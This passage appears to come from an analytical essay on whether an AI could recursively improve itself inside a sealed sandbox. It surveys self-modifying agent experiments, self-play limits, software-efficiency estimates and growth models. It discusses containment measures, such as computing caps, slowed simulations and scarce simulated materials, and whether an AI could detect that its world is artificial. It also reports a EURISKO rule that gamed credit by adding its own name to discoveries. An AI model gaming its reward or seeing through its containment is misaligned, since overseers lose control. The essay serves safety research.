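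These theorems have less bearing on RSI than the word "threshold" suggests. One of the supporting lemmas on what a program can reach uses a program that replaces part of its own text with the next string in a list of all possible strings, ordered from shortest to longest. The program eventually reaches any given string, but the intermediate versions need not be any better than the first. Jiang Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better performance.

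The converse applies only to self-contained programs, and few real systems are self-contained. A program can read a copy of its code that someone else has stored. An AI can also help design a successor without special access to its own workings, as Byrnes's oracle would. Evolution produced human brains without containing a model of itself.

The paper also claims, based on mixed empirical evidence, that today's language models show only partial introspection. In one experiment, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some private access to information about themselves. In another, models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, but no better than they could estimate another model's. The paper calls its view that current models fall short of the threshold an "architectural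 assessment" and says that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't imply it.

They also point to loops that stalled. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has a model criticise and revise its own answers, and the gains stopped after a few rounds. In a 2024 experiment, models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. Those models are now old, and they were editing answers, which is much easier to do in a loop than redesigning the system.

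One conclusion of the formal work is that safety rules have to be enforced from outside everything the program can write to, because a program that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite any safety rule in its own code. A sandbox is meant to provide this kind of outside enforcement.

### Programs that have rewritten themselves

Experiments offer a more direct test than proofs about what is possible. Most of them involve an agent, which in this literature means a language model together with the code around it that supplies tools, instructions and memory. Researchers call this code the scaffold or harness. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

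$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k),$$

where $X_k$ is the thing being modified, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on how well it works, and $I_k$ is the improver, the procedure that proposes and selects changes. For RSI in the strict sense, $I_k$ has to get better as well as $X_k$.

EURISKO, a program Lenat developed in the early 1980s, could change the part of itself that made improvements. Lenat stored its rules of thumb in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so it could use rules to alter other rules. It became famous for winning a tournament in which players designed fleets for a space-war game. The language interpreter and the basic scheme for assigning credit to rules stayed fixed, and Lenat regularly removed poor results by hand. He reported that one new rule rose almost to the top of the rankings merely by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something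 valuable.

EURISKO did not take off. Lenat came to think that such programs lacked common sense, and from 1984 he worked on adding it by hand in the Cyc project. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 proposal, said that nobody had ever reproduced the program's results. It raised the possibility that EURISKO was like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. A later update said that a reader had put Lenat's detailed papers online. Lenat was so closely involved that it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the program.

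The Darwin Gödel Machine is much better documented. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and keeps an archive of earlier versions, as evolution preserves many lineages at once. The first agent was deliberately simple. It used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only view or replace whole files.

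In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from the archive, favouring those that scored well and had few working descendants. A separate model read the logs of that agent's failures and suggested one new feature. The agent then wrote the feature into its own code, and the resulting agent attempted a set of programming tasks. It joined the archive if it could still edit code. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could, so nearly half of the rewrites broke that ability.

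On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were the sort a human engineer might make. Agents became able to view particular lines and replace particular strings, keep a record of earlier attempts, and try a task several times and choose the best answer.

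The agents could change only their own scaffold. The language model, the archive, the selection of parents, the step that diagnosed failures, and the tests all stayed fixed. Jenny Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with Polyglot scores from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
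| No archive, always building on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always building on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The third row is the most informative for RSI. The original agent wrote every modification in that version, and the score still rose from 20 to 39 per cent. So about 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench didn't require agents to become better at improving agents. The other 11 may reflect compounding. In that version, only 32.5 per cent of new agents could still edit code, which fits the idea that improved agents made more competent changes.

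But the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed improver, so part of the advantage may have come from spending more. Some of the finished agents' gains may also have come from using more computation, because trying a task several times takes more of it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) controls for this by testing every agent in its experiments with the same fixed budget. It also requires repeated improvements within a run, gains on tasks not used for selection, and a comparison with a strong human-designed agent.

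The Darwin Gödel Machine does reasonably well on new tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Changing the underlying model gave uneven results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with a different model, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Evidently, some of the agents' improvements worked around the weaknesses of a particular model.

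The run lasted about two weeks and stopped after 80 rounds. The best agent was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the leading commercial ones. The researchers left open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

### The successors of 2026

The next step was to let the improver change as well. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part of an agent that does the task and the part that modifies agents into one program that could edit both. The language model again stayed frozen, as did the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. They ran each version five times and reported the median.

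In one experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 rounds, accuracy on the papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and the robot score from 0.060 to 0.372. The initial zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. When the improver could not change, accuracy ended at 0 per cent and the robot score at 0.213.

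The researchers also adapted the original Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, and it reached 59 per cent and 0.348. These scores were not statistically significantly different from those of the self-editing version. Letting a program edit its own improver therefore removed the need for people to adapt it to each new kind of task, but did not clearly produce better results.

A second experiment tested whether the improvers had learned anything general. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and had them build agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. All the agents initially scored at or near zero. After 50 rounds, the original improver's agents still had a median score of 0, while the evolved improvers' agents scored 0.630. Transferring only the improver gave 0.620, and transferring only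 the part that does tasks gave 0.100. The evolved improvers had developed ways to record which changes worked and to keep notes for later rounds.

This is probably the clearest demonstration so far of a program getting better at improving programs. Part of the gap again comes from the required format, which the original improver failed to get right in 50 rounds, but an improver that can fix such problems in an unfamiliar task is better at its job.

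The results were less impressive when the researchers tested whether improvements compound. They ran the system for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, starting from the evolved improvers and leaving everything editable. It reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 when it started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. The head start saved time but hardly changed the final score, and 200 rounds achieved little more than the frozen improvers had in 50. A human-designed grader scored 0.670, and the system reached 0.700 when it started from that grader. Jenny Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

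Other groups have looked for better ways to choose changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each rewrite responds to one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that also uses an agent's pattern of successes and failures across many tasks, and lets one agent learn from how an agent of another lineage handled the same problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, summarised in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group. In AIDE², according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), one agent rewrites the scaffold of a research agent, again leaving the model frozen, and keeps only the changes that hold up on separate benchmarks.

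*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) accepts that better tools can only get so much out of a frozen model, but argues that progress toward that ceiling need not be steady. It claims that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only while that set grows. The paper hypothesizes that a new scaffold can enlarge the set even though the model is the same, since a new tool might make possible a change that the agent could not have carried out before. It proposes testing this with an experiment that holds the model fixed and varies only the scaffold.

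The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers would like to remove the limit by letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its model and then train a new model. They did not try this, because training a model takes so much computation.

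## How far could an AI improve inside a sealed sandbox?

The second premise of the argument is that an AI in a sealed sandbox can improve itself a great deal using only the processor, memory and data its builders put there. It cannot buy more computing power, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers could in principle have bought enough to train new models.

### One feedback loop out of three

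The research organisation Forethought studies how AI might speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the tools around a model. One turn takes about three months, the time needed to train a leading model, though changes to a finished model take much less.
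- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories then have to adopt the designs and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

A sealed sandbox cuts off the second and third loops. The AI might design a better chip, but it could not have one made. The software loop remains, but in a weaker form than Forethought has in mind. A company that automates its research still has data centres for experiments, and it can collect new text or see how customers use its models. The sandboxed AI has a fixed amount of computing power and gets no new data from outside.

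In 2015 Yampolskiy listed it as an open question whether RSI can happen in an isolated system at all.

### The case for a low ceiling

Matt Mahoney tried to answer this question mathematically. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked a mailing list for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded genetic algorithms, because something other than the agent decides what counts as success. He also excluded any agent that receives outside information on how to improve. He later proposed his own model, which Yampolskiy summarises.

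In Mahoney's model, a goal is a function $G$ that scores any number a program might output. $P(t)$ is the output of program $P$ after $t$ steps, or 0 if it has not finished. The program has goal $G$ if more time never lowers its score and enough additional time always raises it. Roughly, a program $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have the goal, $Q$ scores higher at some time, and $Q$ does not later fall behind permanently. A self-improving program is the first in an endless sequence $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ in which each program writes the next, which improves on it.

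Mahoney then asked how much algorithmic information the later programs contain. The algorithmic information in a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. His result is that this grows at most logarithmically with the number of generations:

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + O(\log n).$$

Anyone who has $P_1$ can recreate $P_n$ by running the sequence until it gets there, so a complete description of $P_n$ needs only $P_1$ and the number $n$. Writing down a number up to a million takes 20 bits, which is less than three typed letters. After a million rounds of self-improvement, the program would therefore contain only about 20 more bits of algorithmic information than it started with, plus a small overhead.

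Yampolskiy concluded that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. He also listed other possible limits on self-improvement. Some problems, such as checkers, leave no room for improvement because researchers have already found perfect play. Others have no general solution at any level of intelligence. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above their own. Small bugs might accumulate over generations until the program fails. A system might also become too complicated to understand itself.

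The difficulty of testing seems especially serious in a sandbox, where the AI has no outside results to correct its mistakes by. Particular problems do have limits, but these do not show that the ceiling is near human ability, since people play checkers, for example, far from perfectly.

Yampolskiy sketched a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program could rewrite itself to solve a problem it supposedly couldn't solve, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. This shows only that a program cannot exceed what it would eventually have achieved with unlimited time and memory, which no actual program has.

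### Getting more out of the same information

The complexity argument has the same weakness. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* agreed that a machine can only build machines it could already simulate, but pointed out that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, but a self-improving AI would look for faster programs.

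Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints out the winner. The winner may be an extraordinary creature, but it has no more algorithmic information than the program's code, because running that code produces it. A few million random changes to the winner would enormously increase its complexity and probably ruin it. Yudkowsky concluded that something can become more capable without becoming more complex. He conceded that a mind without sensory input might be more limited in practice "if it's just running on a laptop".

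Mahoney's definitions are also looser than his result suggests. In the mailing list post *Re: A model of RSI*, Denis (2008) had objected that programs and data are much the same thing, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program that would do better with more time.

A computation can be valuable without adding information. For example, the number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and it already contains, in the mathematical sense, all the information needed to identify them. Finding them (89 and 97) still takes work, and for a similar number with thousands of digits it takes far more work than an ordinary computer can do.

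The most impressive example comes from games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used this to look ahead and find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, so the next search started from a better network, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and overtook a leading chess program in about four hours.

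Programs such as AlphaZero show that a closed system can become superhuman, since they received no outside data about Go or chess while they trained. However, they needed a lot of computing power, and AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. The rules also made it possible to determine without error who had won. The learning method stayed as its designers wrote it, and the programs got better at playing without getting better at designing programs that learn to play.

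*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that what AlphaZero discovered cannot be information in the usual mathematical senses, since deterministic computation cannot create any. It proposes epiplexity as a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Epiplexity is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing limit, where the description includes both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Random noise scores low because no model helps predict it, and endless repetition scores low because a tiny model is enough. Data with a lot of structure scores high, even if a short program generated it.

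A sandbox therefore limits an AI's ability to learn new facts much more than its ability to make better use of facts it knows. The data processing inequality still means that more computation can't settle questions the AI's observations leave open, such as the melting point of an alloy in the host world or the intentions of the people running the simulation. But the AI may already have the information it needs to find proofs, strong chess moves and faster algorithms.

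AI research needs both computation and data about the world. Testing a new training method can take only computation, so an AI could train a small network inside the sandbox and measure whether it learned faster from the available data. But the AI could not tell whether the network had become better at diagnosing patients unless the AI's builders had left it medical records.

### Language models that set their own tasks

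Language models have a harder time than AlphaZero because most writing and reasoning has no rules that determine a winner. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model trains without outside data by inventing tasks and solving them. It learns from both, and an environment checks its work. The model is rewarded for inventing tasks that are difficult but still possible to learn from.

Self-play can improve skills beyond the one being practised. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models played two-player games against themselves, and their scores rose on reasoning benchmarks as well as in the games. But without a technique that evaluated each player's role separately, the models stopped reasoning after 200 training steps and produced empty reasoning traces.

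The gains also tend to level off. *SeRL* (2025) reports that a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 52.7, 52.1 and 52.0 per cent on a mathematics test after its fourth, fifth and sixth rounds. The researchers attributed this to the original model's limited capacity and called unlimited improvement through self-play "currently an unrealistic expectation". *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets challenges for another, also stopped improving after a few rounds. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a model with four billion parameters stopped gaining after the third of six rounds. That result is less surprising because the paper interprets its method as a form of imitation, which naturally limits how far a model can improve.

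*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) offers an explanation for why self-play can stop producing improvement. It uses epiplexity to measure how much a model can learn from tasks set by another model. Stronger task-setters generally produced more learnable material, but strengthening the task-setter could reduce the amount if the solver did not keep up. Without a way to keep the two improving at a similar pace, the gains did not last. *Search Self-play* (2025) gets around the limits of a model's knowledge by giving the task-setter a search tool, which a sealed sandbox would forbid.

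These experiments used fairly small models, and a larger one might have more undeveloped ability to draw on. They are still evidence against assuming that a closed loop will keep producing improvements. Such a loop seems to need a reliable way to judge answers and a continuing supply of suitable problems. Mathematics and programming can provide both without outside data, so I don't expect a low ceiling in those fields.

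### How much room is there for better software?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could make training about $10^{12}$ times more efficient, or 12 orders of magnitude. It calls itself a rough research note, and the calculation is short:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes the brain the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations.
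2. A future model of roughly top human ability might take $10^{29}$ operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude.
3. The brain is not the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work with biological materials. Better data and better algorithms might save another four to ten orders.
4. The total is nine to fifteen orders, with a midpoint of twelve.

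Forethought thinks software gains of about this size would equal around four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if past trends held.

The second step already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that "most" allows the largest models to have used more. Starting from $10^{26}$, the same reasoning leaves six to twelve orders of magnitude of room for improvement, because developers have already used some of it. The final limit is still four to ten orders below the brain's $10^{24}$, or between $10^{20}$ and $10^{14}$ operations.

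The third step is the weakest. Nobody has built a system that learns ten thousand times more efficiently than a person, let alone ten billion times. Part of the expected gain also comes from better data, which an AI in a sealed sandbox would have to make itself. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, rapid software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude.

Past progress gives a firmer idea of what people have achieved so far. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a factor of about six a year. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, $C$, and related it to training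 computation, $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures the benefit of more computation and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six. This figure is very uncertain, because estimates from the three families ranged from no gain to a factor of 50.

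With computation held fixed, these figures imply a gain of about 0.3 units a year, just over half the 0.55 for the leading models as a whole. But the researchers who produced those gains had more chips and more data every year, and an AI in a sandbox would not get more of either.

The lack of new data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of training methods and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times more efficient, or about 24 per cent a year. Some of the data gains came from better filtering, which an AI could do with the text it already had, but others came from collecting far more of the web. Patel and Han thought that data quality might matter less for large models, and that the main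 benefit of better model designs had been to make larger training runs possible. That benefit would be of little use to an AI with fixed hardware.

Some algorithms help more at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times more efficient and very large ones 4 times more efficient. Measuring its benefit after years of growth in computing power would exaggerate how much it could help on the original hardware. Davidson thinks this bias is small for AI companies, which probably compare their algorithms every few months. It could be larger for a sandbox with much less computing power than the company that built it.

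At a growth rate of sixfold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take about 15 years. An AI doing its own research might improve faster, or progress might become harder, depending on the growth conditions discussed in the next section.

### Ten milliseconds and the capped sandbox

These figures let us check the claim in the EURISKO discussion that people nervous about a self-improving program should be about as nervous if it ran for only ten milliseconds. A 3-gigahertz processor completes about 30 million clock cycles in that time. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion in total, to produce one token (a word or fragment of a word). Even at 32 operations per cycle, the processor would finish about half of one per cent of that work.

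EURISKO was not a language model, and a more compact program could do more in the processor's ten milliseconds. Thirty million cycles are enough to sort a list of perhaps a hundred thousand numbers, but they are very few for redesigning a mind. If $10^{24}$ operations cover thirty years of human learning, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ a second, and the ten milliseconds are equivalent to about a millionth of a second of human thought. For an intelligence explosion to happen in that time, the program would have to be vastly more efficient than the brain before it began to improve itself.

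The claim is therefore wrong for anything resembling a known system, but ten milliseconds on one processor is an unusually strict limit. The number of operations matters more than the elapsed time. Ten thousand AI chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, would complete about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a month, which is within the range of a leading model's training run.

This supports the other participant's suggestion of a slow processor. A related proposal is to run the AI and its simulated world on the same limited hardware. If the AI grew, the whole simulation would run more slowly as seen from outside, which would give people more time to stop it. The AI would notice no change in speed. Another proposal is to make processors in the simulated world out of a scarce material, so the AI cannot build many. One objection is that such a convenient shortage might be a clue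 that the world is artificial, though a weak one for an AI that has never seen any other world.

A cap on computing speed can let an AI think at a useful speed and still make retraining very slow. Suppose a sandbox allows two trillion operations a second, enough for the 100-billion-parameter model to write ten tokens a second. The table shows how long training a new model would take under this cap, depending on how efficient training had become.

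| Operations needed for training | Time in the capped sandbox |
|---|---|
| $10^{26}$, Kaplan's upper figure for most 2026 Claude models | 1.6 million years |
| $10^{23}$, after a thousandfold gain | 1,600 years |
| $10^{20}$, the cautious end of Forethought's limit | 1.6 years |
| $10^{17}$, the middle of Forethought's range | 14 hours |
| $10^{14}$, the optimistic end | 50 seconds |

The cap would be a very strong barrier to retraining at today's efficiency, and even after a thousandfold improvement. It would fail if an AI could get near the middle of Forethought's range, but the AI would have to discover most of those improvements through experiments run under the same cap.

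The AI could still make smaller changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on real software problems without retraining its model, and Forethought cites an estimate that selected improvements to finished models raise performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. An AI might also retrain part of itself, or train a small specialised model. A cap on computation low enough to prevent all of this would leave the AI too slow to be very useful.

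People would also have to lower the cap as they put more efficient systems into the sandbox. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a computing allowance a thousand times too small to train a particular kind of model would be enough in just under four years.

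## Under what conditions does self-improvement run away?

An AI that improves itself becomes a better researcher, but it also uses up the easy discoveries. The third premise of the argument, that the gains compound too quickly for people to respond, depends on which of these effects is stronger.

Ord starts from a simple equation for the rate at which an AI improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

Here $A$ is some measure of the AI's ability, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ determines how much a better AI speeds up further progress. If $r = 1$, doubling the AI's ability doubles the rate of progress. If $r$ is above 1, the rate more than doubles, and if $r$ is below 1, it less than doubles.

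The value of $r$ hardly matters at first. The three systems in the table all start with an ability of 1 and initially improve at 100 per cent a year.

| | After 6 months | After 11 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 1.56 | 2.13 | 36 |
| $r = 1$ | 1.65 | 2.50 | 22,000 |
| $r = 2$ | 2.00 | 12.0 | infinite after 1 year |

Growth is exponential when $r = 1$. For any $r$ above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, so it passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord isn't sure anybody in the field expects a real AI to do this. Such an equation can still describe growth well over many orders of magnitude, until growth reaches a limit that the equation leaves out.

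Yudkowsky's comparison with reinvested bonds is the case $r = 1$, where growth is exponential at whatever rate one assumes. The equation only partly supports his view that self-improvement would either die out quickly or go "FOOM". Growth is exactly exponential only if $r$ is exactly 1, but progress doesn't die out quickly if $r$ is slightly lower. With $r = 0.8$ and the same start as in the table, the AI's ability grows 243-fold in ten years, while its growth rate falls gradually from 100 to 33 per cent a year.

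### Where the exponent comes from

Recent estimates of $r$ build on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is now the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is their productivity.

The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and make the same discoveries. With $\lambda = 0.7$, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 per cent.

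The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, once technology is a hundred times better, the same researchers achieve only a tenth of their former percentage growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

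If the number of researchers stays fixed and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows down. But suppose AI does the research. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that an AI twice as efficient needs half the computation for the same work. A fixed amount of computing power, $C$, can then run twice as many AI researchers. The research labour is $L = CA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

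$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

This is Ord's equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so growth runs away if $\lambda > \beta$, meaning that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers it by 13 per cent.

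Ord points out that this models only an efficiency explosion, in which AI researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous but no smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, particularly tasks with no clear way to score the results.

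### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the condition with a small example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

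Eth and Davidson count how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Growth runs away if this number is above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of total effort. In Jones's model, this number is $\lambda/\beta$ in steady growth.

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. They allowed for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better tools around a model, and arrived at a rough range of 1 to 4.

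However, all these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress may have come from running bigger experiments, and each new generation of hardware may have made more ideas easy to find. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. A sealed sandbox has fixed hardware, so this is the relevant range for the argument, and it spans the threshold.

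Progress could still be fast if returns were below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year. If returns are 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

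AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If an AI already has more ideas than it can test, a million more AI researchers may not help much.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

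$Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, and $L$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research. The weight $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of $K$ and $L$, and Davidson uses one half. The number $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other.

Today's pace corresponds to $K = L = 1$. If $\rho$ is negative and thinking increases without limit, the term $L^\rho$ shrinks to zero, which leaves a maximum pace of

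$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = -0.2$, the limit is $2^5 = 32$, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could not make software progress more than about 30 times as fast as it is today. The table shows how quickly the limit begins to matter for different values of $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with a million times the thinking | Maximum pace |
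|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used the value −0.4, from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall. Davidson was told that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace between about 2 and 100.

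He doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but here they are used to predict the effect of a millionfold change. They also cover the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI could supply cleverer and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. A research team with abundant AI labour could also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

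Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect early on but a large effect later.

Much therefore depends on a number nobody has measured well. Models that omit bottlenecks reach explosive growth very easily. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes one in which this requires AI to take over only 13 per cent of tasks. The article treats real bottlenecks as important, but also finds that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset the drag.

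### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is Davidson's parameter. If $\sigma$ is above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough that there is no maximum pace, and the condition for runaway growth is again $\lambda > \beta$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, there is a maximum pace, and growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

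A company's purchases reveal $\sigma$ if the company spends its money efficiently. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\!\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant},$$

where $K$ is computing power for research, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of computation.

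They found $\sigma = 2.58$. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computation, a company uses six times as much computation per employee. This suggests that computation and labor are good substitutes, and that a lack of computing power need not stop an explosion.

They then changed one assumption and supposed that the number of experiments close in size to the leading models matters, rather than the raw amount of computation. When they allowed for the size of those models, $\sigma$ came out at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

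The results differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As computation got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it were replacing researchers. But the leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, and the same growing share is what one would expect if companies couldn't do without those experiments.

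The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computation differently, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of every variation they tried as qualitatively similar.

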